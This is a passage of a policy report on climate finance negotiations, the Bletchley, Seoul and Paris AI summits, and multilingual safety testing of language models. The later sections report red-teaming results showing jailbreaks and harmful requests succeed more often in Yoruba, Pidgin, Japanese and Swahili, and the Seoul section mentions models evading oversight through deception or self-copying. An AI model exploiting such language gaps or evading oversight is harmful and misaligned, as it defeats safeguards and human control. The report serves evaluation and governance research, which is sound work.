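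Public climate finance comes mainly from aid budgets (Gabbatiss, 2026, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*), so it tends to fall when donors cut aid. Oxfam estimated public climate finance at $95.3 billion in 2022 and expected planned aid cuts to reduce it to $73–79 billion in 2025.

### India's objection in Baku

Governments negotiated a successor to the $100 billion goal at COP29, the 2024 conference in Baku. Developing countries had asked developed countries to mobilise $1.3 trillion a year from 2025. The agreed goal was at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024), a document of the UN climate convention, says "all actors" should work towards the $1.3 trillion. It puts the needs that developing countries had costed at $455–584 billion a year.

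The new goal is also easier to meet than the old one. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries* credits rich countries only with their share of what the World Bank and other development banks provide. The Baku decision recognises that governments intend to count all of it. If a bank lends $10 billion for climate projects and the rich countries' share is $7 billion, the new method adds $3 billion to the total without anybody paying more. The goal also isn't adjusted for inflation. If prices rise 2 per cent a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what $241 billion bought in 2024.

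Chandni Raina, an adviser in India's finance ministry, called the $300bn climate finance goal "too little" and "too distant" at COP29's closing session. India and Cuba also objected to the weight given to development-bank money, according to Climate Home News' *Fractious COP29 lands $300bn climate finance goal, dashing hopes of the poorest*.

India also complained about the procedure. The climate conference decides by consensus, as the nuclear review conferences do, but The Wire's *We have seen what you have done* recounts that the conference president, Mukhtar Babayev, brought down his gavel before India could object. The decision stood. A government's power to block a text therefore depends on the chair letting it speak in time.

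### Belém and Antalya

A year later, at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, the adopted text repeated the call for $1.3 trillion a year and added a tripling of adaptation finance, UN News (2025) reported. Developing countries had wanted to triple an earlier adaptation goal of $40 billion a year to $120 billion by 2030, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*. The adopted text instead set a deadline of 2035 and did not specify the amount to be tripled. Tripling the earlier goal would give $120 billion a year, while tripling the amount the OECD recorded for 2024 would give $104 billion.

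COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, left the proposed $120 billion target undecided. The Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an "Antalya pact", but the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) notes that the text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the EU's demands about fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on money.

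Donors' own plans look worse. Gabbatiss found that new pledges of public climate finance came to about $11.7 billion a year for the rest of the decade, down from roughly $40 billion a year before. Five countries had made new multi-year pledges, and Britain was the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan had not announced new ones, and the United States had withdrawn from international climate efforts. Some donors spend without announcing a plan first, so pledges are an imperfect guide. Still, the OECD's total would have to grow by more than 7 per cent every year from its 2024 level to reach $300 billion in 2035.

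No single country is in breach of the climate finance goal, because the countries promised the money jointly and did not divide it into shares. When the United States left, no other donor had to give more. The IAEA, by contrast, can report which members paid their share of its Technical Cooperation Fund.

Solomon Islands was the first country to pledge money for the next round of the Green Climate Fund, the UN's main climate fund, as the fund announced during the Antalya talks (Green Climate Fund, 2026). As a small island state, it would normally expect to receive such money.

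### A fund for damage

Climate change causes some harm that countries cannot adapt to, such as land lost to the sea or a town destroyed by a flood. Negotiators call this loss and damage. Vulnerable countries campaigned for years for a fund to pay for it, and governments agreed to create one in 2022.

The fund invited its first proposals at Belém, and 119 countries asked for a total of $2.8 billion, according to Geographical. CarbonCopy's *Can the nascent Loss and Damage Fund deliver for Nepal?* reported that donors had pledged about $800 million, of which about $350 million was available for programmes. Countries had therefore requested about eight times the amount available. In April 2026 the fund warned that it could run out of capital by the end of 2027.

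The fund's first test was Nepal, where floods on the Bhote Koshi river in August 2026 did damage that the government put at around $5 billion, a tenth of the country's yearly output. The fund's board held an extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million, less than half of one per cent of Nepal's losses, to try out requests made outside the normal application period. By 11 November the fund had reserved aid for nobody else, and Nepal had not yet received its money, according to Il Post's *Il fondo per i danni climatici non ha ancora ripagato nessuno* (2026).

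At Antalya, the Arab Group and the Philippines wanted the conference to ask for rules on rapid payment, and China wanted a deadline for them, so that the next disaster would not require another special meeting. The EU called this micro-managing, and the co-chairs removed the reference. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, also reports that one draft called on developed countries for "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". A later draft only encouraged efforts to scale up the fund, and the final text dropped the mention of adequate and predictable resources. Mexico's "duty to contribute" was weakened in much the same way in 1968.

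Prospect reported that a Nepali minister called payment a matter of "legal and moral liability" and named China, the United States and India as the big emitters that owed it. India, which had asked for more money in Baku, was facing a claim from its neighbour two years later. But the fund does not pay compensation. Arabinda Misra of TERI University in India told ThePrint that it involves no admission of fault, no formula linking payments to emissions and no claim that a country can enforce. He added that it was too early to say scientists had confirmed that climate change caused the flood.

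### How the small islands won a number

The Alliance of Small Island States has 39 members, which together produce less than 1 per cent of the world's emissions. They therefore can't bargain by threatening to pollute more. Yet they got a limit of 1.5°C of warming into the Paris Agreement when most large emitters had settled on 2°C.

The islands at first failed to secure a 1.5°C limit. The 2009 Copenhagen accord mentioned only 2°C as a limit, but it included a promise to review that figure by 2015 and consider 1.5°C. The expert review that followed concluded that 2°C was not a safe level of warming. The islands could then cite findings from the UN process itself instead of only pleading for their survival.

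The other part was an alliance that Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together and that became the High Ambition Coalition. It included the EU and many African, Caribbean and Pacific states, and the United States and Brazil joined during the Paris conference. The alliance broke up the usual division between rich and poor countries, and made it awkward for other large emitters to hold out while claiming to defend vulnerable countries.

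The final text commits countries to hold warming well below 2°C and to "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. The big emitters gave up fairly little by agreeing to this, because each still writes its own plan and nobody can penalise a weak one. In return, the islands accepted a Paris conference decision, adopted at American insistence, that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation.

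The 1.5°C figure has still been useful to the islands. The Paris conference asked the UN's climate science panel to study warming of 1.5°C, and the panel's 2018 report found that staying within that limit would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall to net zero around 2050. Governments and companies have since built their targets around that date. In 2025 the International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion that Vanuatu had campaigned for, treated 1.5°C as the agreement's primary temperature goal and found that a state which breaches its climate obligations may owe reparation. The opinion is not binding, but it partly reopens the question of liability that the islands had given up in Paris.

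The islands' influence did not bring them the emission cuts. From January 2027 the world can emit only about 88 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, according to *Five days to COP31* (Gharde and Larkin, 2026). That is roughly two years of emissions at current rates. The alliance has also become harder to hold together. Chatterjee and Kung reported that at Antalya some island states joined the EU, under the High Ambition Coalition's name, to demand a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, while others opposed it.

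### Designing a fund for AI capacity

A country without a frontier lab is in much the same position as the Marshall Islands. It could plausibly win a safety threshold in an agreement, as the islands won the 1.5°C goal, and then find that the labs exceed it. On money, the record of climate finance is more instructive and bears directly on proposals such as the AI capacity fund under discussion at the United Nations.

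Naming a sum was useful because it let everyone see that donors missed their $100 billion target in 2020. A sum works better if the agreement also divides it among the donors and raises it with inflation.

The target date matters more for AI than for climate. Most leaders who agreed to the 2035 goal have terms that end before then, and official progress reports begin only in 2028. An AI fund on that schedule would pay for skills and equipment several generations of models out of date. Yearly amounts, with accounts published a few months after each year ends, would suit such a fund better.

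Donors to an AI fund will probably want to count computing time, whose value is even easier to inflate than a loan's. Suppose a company donates data centre credits with a list price of $100 million. Recipients use half before the credits expire, and the computing costs the company 40 per cent of list price to supply. The donation is worth $100 million at face value, $50 million by what recipients used, and $20 million by what the company spent. Negotiators need to choose among these figures before anyone pledges, because afterwards donors will defend whichever figure suits them. They also need a baseline year for existing aid, so that donors cannot relabel existing health projects as AI projects.

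Control over spending is easier to win than money. Developing countries will keep a majority on the Adaptation Fund's new 17-member board, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. That gives them a say over what the fund pays for, but does not oblige anyone to contribute. Nepal's experience suggests agreeing in advance on who can release emergency money and what evidence they need. Recipients could also copy the two-part climate plan, accepting costly testing or reporting duties only to the extent that funding covers them.

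### No agreed debt

The case for climate payments rests on past emissions. Rich countries burned most of the fuel that has warmed the planet so far, scientists can estimate each country's share, and governments accepted in 1992 that they have "common but differentiated responsibilities". AI has no agreed equivalent. Most of the damage that safety agreements are meant to prevent has not happened, and the developers are companies rather than countries, some with users and investors all over the world. Labs arguably owe something for the text and labour they have taken from other countries, but no government has accepted a formula for calculating that debt.

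This makes the case for an AI fund weaker in one respect, since the islands got no right to compensation even though emissions were measured. A fund for AI would need another basis, such as the donors' own interest in having competent testers abroad or their wish to keep countries from turning to a rival supplier. Those motives can produce money quickly, but only for as long as donors have them.

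The ability to pay is more concentrated in AI than in climate finance, however. Five American companies expect their 2026 spending, mostly on data centres for AI, to be more than double the climate finance goal for 2035. A small charge on that spending would raise a large fund if the governments that can tax those companies agreed to impose it.

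## The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, 2023 to 2025

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the first AI safety agreement. The signatories from the Global South were Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and, by some definitions, Singapore and Türkiye. Unlike climate negotiators, the governments did not put a sum of money into the agreement.

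### Who was missing

Only three of Africa's 54 states signed the Bletchley Declaration, only two from Latin America, and none from the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. The British hosts published a list of the countries that attended but not of those they left out, so a country's absence from the list does not prove that it was not invited. UKTN (2023) listed South Africa in October among the countries likely to attend, but South Africa did not sign. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, youth campaigners mostly from the Global South, suggests three reasons for a country's absence: its government may not have been invited, may have lacked the staff to contribute, or may have seen little on the agenda that concerned it.

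Britain was selective about which rich countries it invited, too. By early September it had invited six of the EU's 27 members, and those six signed. The European Union also signed, which gave the other 21 some representation, but nobody signed for the African Union.

Shortly before the summit, Sumaya Nur Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* explained why rich governments like small meetings. Fewer parties agree faster, only a few countries host the leading labs, and rules made by a small group can spread later, as the EU's data protection law did. Adan thought these arguments had merit but would fail over time. AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, and one country that lets somebody publish a tool for designing biological weapons could endanger all the others. Adan also pointed to two agreements led by large economies, on investment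 and on counterfeit goods, that faltered after other countries came to distrust them. Opposition inside Europe did at least as much to defeat both agreements, which weakens them as examples.

### What the Bletchley signatories agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mostly concerns frontier AI, which the signatories took to include some narrower systems that could do similar harm. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", caused by misuse or loss of control. They were particularly worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation.

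The signatories address developing countries in only part of one sentence, where they "welcome" approaches that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". This is weaker than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members "shall" co-operate, because welcoming an approach obliges nobody to adopt it.

"Resolve" is the strongest verb in the declaration, and governments used it for their commitments to keep working together on frontier risk, support an inclusive network of scientific research and sustain a global dialogue. They would build a shared understanding of the risks and write their own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". They assigned frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

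On the second day, a smaller group of governments took up more practical business. *Safety Testing*, the UK government's statement of that session (2023), lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, along with ten companies. They agreed that governments would help test the next generation of models before and after release. India's technology minister had been due to discuss a framework among "like-minded nations" that day, but India is not on the list.

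Under that plan, the governments intended to share test results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely and appropriately. They would also look to support testing in developing countries "as appropriate". Early knowledge of a model's dangerous abilities might have been the most useful thing Bletchley offered a country like Kenya or Indonesia, but the governments with the results kept full discretion over whether to share them.

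The wider group did get a role in the science. All the countries at the Bletchley summit backed a report on the state of knowledge about frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and each could send a representative to its advisory panel, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). By May 2026, more than 30 countries supported the resulting series of reports, according to Antara's *Indonesia pushes for public protection in AI development* (2026).

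### Money beside the declaration

On the first day of the summit Britain also announced an £80 million ($100 million) collaboration on AI in Africa with Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, of which Britain's share was £38 million. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) lists the targets as at least eight research laboratories at African universities, help for at least ten countries in writing AI rules, and AI that works in 46 African languages. Canada's development research agency, IDRC, valued the collaboration at C$130 million over five years. This funding for the whole continent was not much larger than the roughly $76.5 million over five years that Rwanda alone had earmarked for its own AI policy.

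The announcement included praise from ministers of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the only three African signatories. But like the nuclear agency's technical projects, the help did not depend on joining. The programme was for sub-Saharan Africa in general, and if all ten countries due for help with their rules are African, at least seven of them had not signed. The help may have earned the hosts goodwill, and it let them answer the complaint that their summit ignored the poor.

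### What the ministers wanted

Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, was the most direct about investment. In the British announcement, Ingabire argued that Africa had fallen behind in earlier technological revolutions because it produced too little itself, and said Rwanda meant to become the continent's "proof of concept hub". Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023, and the start-up InstaDeep had chosen the country for its African research hub, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*.

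Kenya and Nigeria did not yet have national AI strategies (Quenum, 2023, *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities*). Kenya's minister, Eliud Owallo, wanted developing countries not to be "left behind in the AI revolution". Bosun Tijani of Nigeria spoke of a historic opportunity and of helping to create value from AI. The Philippine government thanked Britain for including it and wanted to learn about standards and share research. Its objectives also included training, according to the UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*.

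Other ministers talked mostly about harms their citizens already knew. Indonesia's deputy minister, Nezar Patria, listed deepfakes, phishing, copyright, job losses and data privacy in VOINews' *Indonesia underlines importance of ethical use of AI* (2023), and asked for an inclusive global forum. India's Rajeev Chandrasekhar feared a repeat of social media, where governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation, which led to toxicity and misinformation. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) also records his view that a coalition of nations should shape the rules, rather than "one country or two countries", which is a claim to status as much as a view about safety.

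Ministers choose such words for an audience, and those in the British announcement appeared beside a donor's. Still, the pattern is fairly consistent. None of these remarks mentions losing control of an AI system, a risk prominent in the declaration these governments had just signed. Britain's summary of the meeting describes the same divide more politely. Participants disagreed about which risks came first, and many wanted present harms addressed as urgently as those at the frontier.

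### An argument that bystanders matter

A month after Bletchley, three researchers connected with the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group on AI risk, made a case for countries like theirs to take frontier AI seriously. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) focus on "highly capable AI", meaning systems that outdo the best humans at high-level tasks, can make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic position. They assume, citing others for the argument, that such a system could cause a global catastrophe if its goals departed from human values. Having no labs would therefore not protect a country, and they set out to show that such a country could also affect the likelihood of a catastrophe.

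Training AI takes computing power, and some of it may be in the Global South, where governments can regulate data centres on their own territory regardless of who owns the computers. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them among the world's 500 fastest. Abungu and colleagues cite an estimate that only 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were large enough, at 10 megawatts or more, to host an AI supercomputer. They thought sites in South Africa and Singapore probably qualified, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity for India.

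Ten megawatts no longer buys much. Suppose that one of Nvidia's H100 chips, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A 10-megawatt site then holds about 7,100 chips, and the time it needs for a frontier-scale training run of 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ ÷ (7,100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or roughly 400 days. A gigawatt site could do it in four. Newer chips shorten both figures, but the conclusion stands that this kind of influence belongs to India and the few others that can attract the largest sites, and not to most of the countries that were absent from Bletchley.

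Countries where companies hire people to rate AI models' answers could also set conditions on that work. Developers use the ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. This source of influence looks weaker now than in 2023, because developers do much more of their training on tasks that software can grade, and because a company can move rating work abroad more easily than a data centre.

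The claim about openly released models has held up better. Anyone who downloads a powerful model can train it further, possibly into something more dangerous, with far less equipment than it takes to build one. As a result, many more governments have AI development to police.

The remaining claim is that the story developing countries settle on about AI could matter as much in diplomacy as their past arguments about climate and patents. They influenced climate talks by arguing that a move away from carbon would slow their growth, and patent rules by arguing that public health matters more than intellectual property. Abungu and colleagues worry that these countries may come to believe they must have their own highly capable AI in order to develop, which would make them more likely to build it and less likely to support limits on it.

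Most governments that have this leverage in theory would be reluctant to use it. Their ministers went to Bletchley to attract the data centres and rating jobs, and a government that has courted a cloud company for years will hesitate to threaten it with inspections. Several countries could set the same conditions together more easily than one could alone.

### Seoul's two groups

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, formalised the split from Bletchley's second day. On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They represented the same governments that had agreed on testing at Bletchley, and Singapore was again the only one that anyone would count as part of the Global South. The leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes and cooperation between them, and promised to include "a wide range of international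 stakeholders" in later conversations. They also endorsed an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

The following day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Compared with the Bletchley list, theirs included Mexico and New Zealand but not Brazil, China or Ireland. The statement describes the dangers more specifically than the Bletchley text, including models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

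The governments also implicitly divided the work. They recognised a role in promoting outside tests of models "developed in our jurisdictions", which did not apply to Kenya or Chile. But they also accepted that they should have frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that people in their countries can use, which applies to every country. Countries without labs therefore took on a task for which most had no staff.

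In return, the ministers recognised that AI's benefits "should be shared equitably" and committed to promoting AI education and capacity building. They wrote that methods for testing models should account for cultural and linguistic diversity, a point absent from the Bletchley testing plan. They offered no money and set a date only for the threshold proposals.

Individual countries' positions at the Seoul summit are hard to distinguish. For example, the Philippine minister, Ivan John Uy, repeated the summit's three official headings in order when he called on governments to "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity", according to *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Outside the summit, Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) urged governments to look beyond a "narrow but important focus on safety" and asked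 Britain to support local leadership of AI in developing countries.

### Paris without Washington or London

France and India co-chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The published list of signatories includes 57 states, though it numbers them to 58 because Estonia appears twice, and press counts ran as high as 61. African signatories rose from three to seven: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The African Union Commission also signed. Brazil and China returned as signatories, and Thailand, Kazakhstan and Uruguay signed for the first time. The Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had signed both earlier texts, are not on the list. Barbados is also absent, although its technology minister, Marsha Caddle, gave the keynote speech at an official side event.

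The three texts moved in a clear direction.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that signed | 28 | 27 | 57 |
| African states | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Dangers described | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Help with weapons; models that evade oversight | Risks to "information integrity" |
| Help for developing countries | "welcome" policies that "could help" | "recognize the need to strengthen" joint research and training | Stress the "need and urgency" to "assist" |

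The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not contain the word "frontier". The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but the statement omits the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. Their priorities were wider access to AI, open and trustworthy technology, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. The statement also announces a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", to support skills, data, compute and finance, but gives no budget for it. Five of the nine founding members were from the Global South: Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

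The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign, Reuters reported, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister would say only that Britain signed what was in its "national interest". The British government later complained that the text contained little practical detail and little about global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, suspected that Britain feared losing American cooperation with its safety institute. The United States, which has the most frontier labs, thus did not sign the text that offered developing countries the most.

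Campaigners were not satisfied either. Nicolás Grossman, also of the Global Center, told New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) that governments had missed a chance to address the deep inequalities that AI contributes to. Lalani wanted future declarations to name particular problems and include commitments that developing countries had initiated. Before the summit, Podar and colleagues had asked for a study, within six months, of the barriers to safety institutes in the Global South, and for steps towards a moratorium on autonomous weapons. The Paris statement sets no such deadline, and it could not include the weapons request because it covers only civil uses of AI.

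### Whose words, and what came of them

Most of the drafting records from the AI summits are not public, so researchers can rarely attribute a phrase to one government, as they can with Mexico's amendments in the nuclear negotiations, where the telegrams are open. Seoul's wording on languages fits what Kenya, India and Indonesia needed from testing, but South Korea and Japan had the same interest. India and Indonesia raised deepfakes and misinformation at Bletchley, and the text there mentions disinformation, but several other participants who were worried about elections raised the same issues. The Paris warning against market concentration would suit India, but also France, where Mistral AI is based.

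A draft of the Paris statement gives a little evidence of when countries could have influenced it. The Council of the European Union (2025) sent its members' delegations a version dated 7 February, three days before the summit opened. That version already contains the sentence about assisting developing countries, word for word as in the final text. The later changes were minor. The final text names the founders of the new platform and replaces a line about mapping AI governance with one taking note of discussions elsewhere. Any influence on the main promises therefore came earlier, during the preparations. India had the best access to those preparations. Its official Abhishek Singh co-chaired the working group on governance, in which 29 states met over seven months, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

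So the evidence for influence is stronger for countries that ran a summit than for those that only signed. The change of subject between Bletchley and Paris matched what ministers from the Global South had wanted since 2023, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* later linked it to a widespread fear of exclusion from AI. But France also wanted a summit about investment and open models, and would probably have moved the agenda that way even with fewer African signatures.

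Of the Global South countries that signed at Bletchley, only Singapore had joined the leaders' group by Seoul. Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 as its only African member. In April 2025, Rwanda hosted the African summit in Kigali that the Paris signatories had named as a milestone. India hosted the summit after Paris, in New Delhi in February 2026.

The funding for Africa did begin. The British aid record, the FCDO's *AI for Development*, lists the programme as under way. The FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* includes one result, PROMPTS, an app for mothers made by the health organisation Jacaranda Health. USAID, the US aid agency, was also a partner, and in the 2023 announcement one of its officials spoke of a "moral obligation" to see that AI benefits underserved communities. The United States closed the agency in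 July 2025, less than two years into a five-year plan.

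## Testing models in local languages: Kenya, India and the safety institutes

Ministers meeting in Seoul in 2024 wrote that methods for testing AI models should take account of different languages and cultures. Kenya has since done some of this testing with the safety institutes of richer countries. India has launched its own institute and backed a research network that covers much of the Global South. Developers write most of their safety training and tests in English, so people who can check a model in Swahili or Telugu can make a useful contribution.

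### What a test in another language involves

A safety test consists of a list of prompts and rules for marking the answers. Some prompts ask for help with something harmful, such as tax evasion, and others are innocent. Testers translate the prompts, give them to the model in each language, record how often its answers are acceptable, and compare the results with those in English.

Answers are hard to score for safety because a harmless one can mean either that the model understood a harmful request and declined it, or that it misunderstood and replied with nonsense. In the second case, the model is harmless only until it learns the language better. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tried to distinguish the two. It put 400 prompts to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people scored the answers for comprehension as well as harm.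 Most models refused less often in the two Nigerian languages than in English, and harmful requests succeeded more often. Where models understood little, most of their apparent safety came from failing to engage with the question. In Pidgin, requests involving cultural stereotypes were the most likely to get past the safeguards.

So a model's safety record in a language can get worse as its command of the language improves, unless its safety training improves too.

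### Why safeguards trained in English weaken

After a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, using sample conversations and human ratings that are mostly in English. They have tended to assume that this training also works in other languages, because the model already connects words with the same meaning across languages.

Safety training carries over only partly between languages. *LSR* (2026), a paper on West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training on human ratings cut harmful answers by about 45 per cent in languages with plenty of online text but by only 20 per cent in languages with little. If a model gave 40 harmful answers per 100 prompts before this training, it would give about 22 afterwards in the first group and 32 in the second.

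*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models, using prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Researchers can measure a characteristic pattern in a model's internal activity when it is about to refuse. For most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced this pattern at less than a tenth of its strength in English. Literal translations and versions rewritten for the local culture produced almost identical internal activity. This suggests that the models detected the subject of the request but did not connect it to refusing.

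Text in African languages is also scarce. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5 per cent of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English, compared with 13.3 per cent for Russian. On a set of seven tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, averaged 81 per cent in English and 67 per cent across 14 African languages.

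Azime and colleagues also sorted languages by how ready they are for a safety test, based on the amount of text, benchmark results, national AI policy and number of speakers. Only 58 of the more than 2,000 languages spoken in Africa ranked above the lowest of the four categories. A national AI policy is a rough indicator of readiness, since a government can publish a strategy without collecting any text, but the amount of text and the benchmark results also suggest that most African languages are not ready.

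### Kenya joins the network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported that Kenya was the only African founding member. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at the meeting that shared approaches to safety should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", according to the Kenya News Agency.

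After a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, the UK government announced. The American institute had also dropped the word, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brookings saw this as part of a shift toward treating safety mainly as a matter of testing and standards. The network still had all ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

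Members have run three joint tests, and Kenya's role grew with each.

| Joint test | Models | Languages | Kenya's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in a test of ability | None |
| Second, up to February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Checked and analysed Swahili |
| Third, results in July 2025 | Two unnamed models, working as agents | 9 | Swahili again, and ten new tasks |

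The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the first test by themselves, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The reports on the other two tests do not list the United States as a participant.

### Two models in ten languages

The second test is the network's main work on safety in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute led the test and the network's other members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The models tested were Mistral Large, from Mistral AI, and Gemma 2, from Google, both of which anyone could download.

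The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking", which means trying to get a model to break its rules. A third AI model graded every answer. People at the participating institutes then checked the grades, and their grade was final where the two differed.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average, and the other 73.7 per cent. Results in the other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to jailbreaking prompts only about half the time.

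The models also had weaknesses in languages with a great deal of online text, such as Japanese and English. Jailbreaking attempts in Japanese succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the best-scoring other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

A gap of 10 to 15 per cent looks small beside the finding that most harmful prompts in African languages keep less than a tenth of the English refusal signal, partly because the two studies measured different things. A model can give an acceptable answer without a strong internal signal to refuse. The joint test also included innocent prompts, which bring the languages' scores closer together. If half the prompts were innocent and the model handled those equally well in every language, a gap of 12 points overall would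 mean a gap of 24 points on the harmful half.

Kenya's institute wrote the analysis of Swahili. Its checkers found replies that mixed Swahili with English or came entirely in English, and others that repeated the prompt or answered a different question. In some cases the model gave part of the harmful information before refusing, whereas in English it had simply refused. The AI judge also made mistakes, such as recording "no refusal" for an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi", which means "Sorry, I can't".

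The AI judge and the human checkers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rate, 18.9 per cent, in Japanese. Swahili was not among the six. The level of agreement may overstate the AI judge's accuracy, because the Japanese team reported that the checkers could see the judge's verdict and which model they were marking. Most languages had few checkers, and most results come from a single run. Vij and colleagues present the numbers as indicative and the method as the main product.

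### Tasks written in Kenya

Translated prompts still reflect the places where they were written. Many prompts in the second test came from an American-led benchmark or a Japanese one, and some asked about Japanese celebrities. The Canadian team, which checked Cantonese, pointed out that a question about copying a T. S. Eliot poem tests nothing in places where the poem's copyright has expired.

Kenya contributed its own material to the third test. The test covered "agents", AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, and the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). One part, led by Singapore, looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven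 of the eight task sets came from existing public collections. Kenya wrote the eighth for this test, with ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools that the agents would use.

Those ten were only about an eighth of the 79 fraud tasks, but writing tasks lets a country decide which dangers the network looks for. The institutes then translated the whole set into eight languages, so Kenya's examples were also used to test agents in Korean and French.

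### Staff, money and access to models

The network's reports don't give a budget or headcount for Kenya's institute, but their contributor lists, which seem to be grouped by country, give some indication of its size. The group that appears to be Kenya's has the same four people in both reports. The second test had 46 contributors in total.

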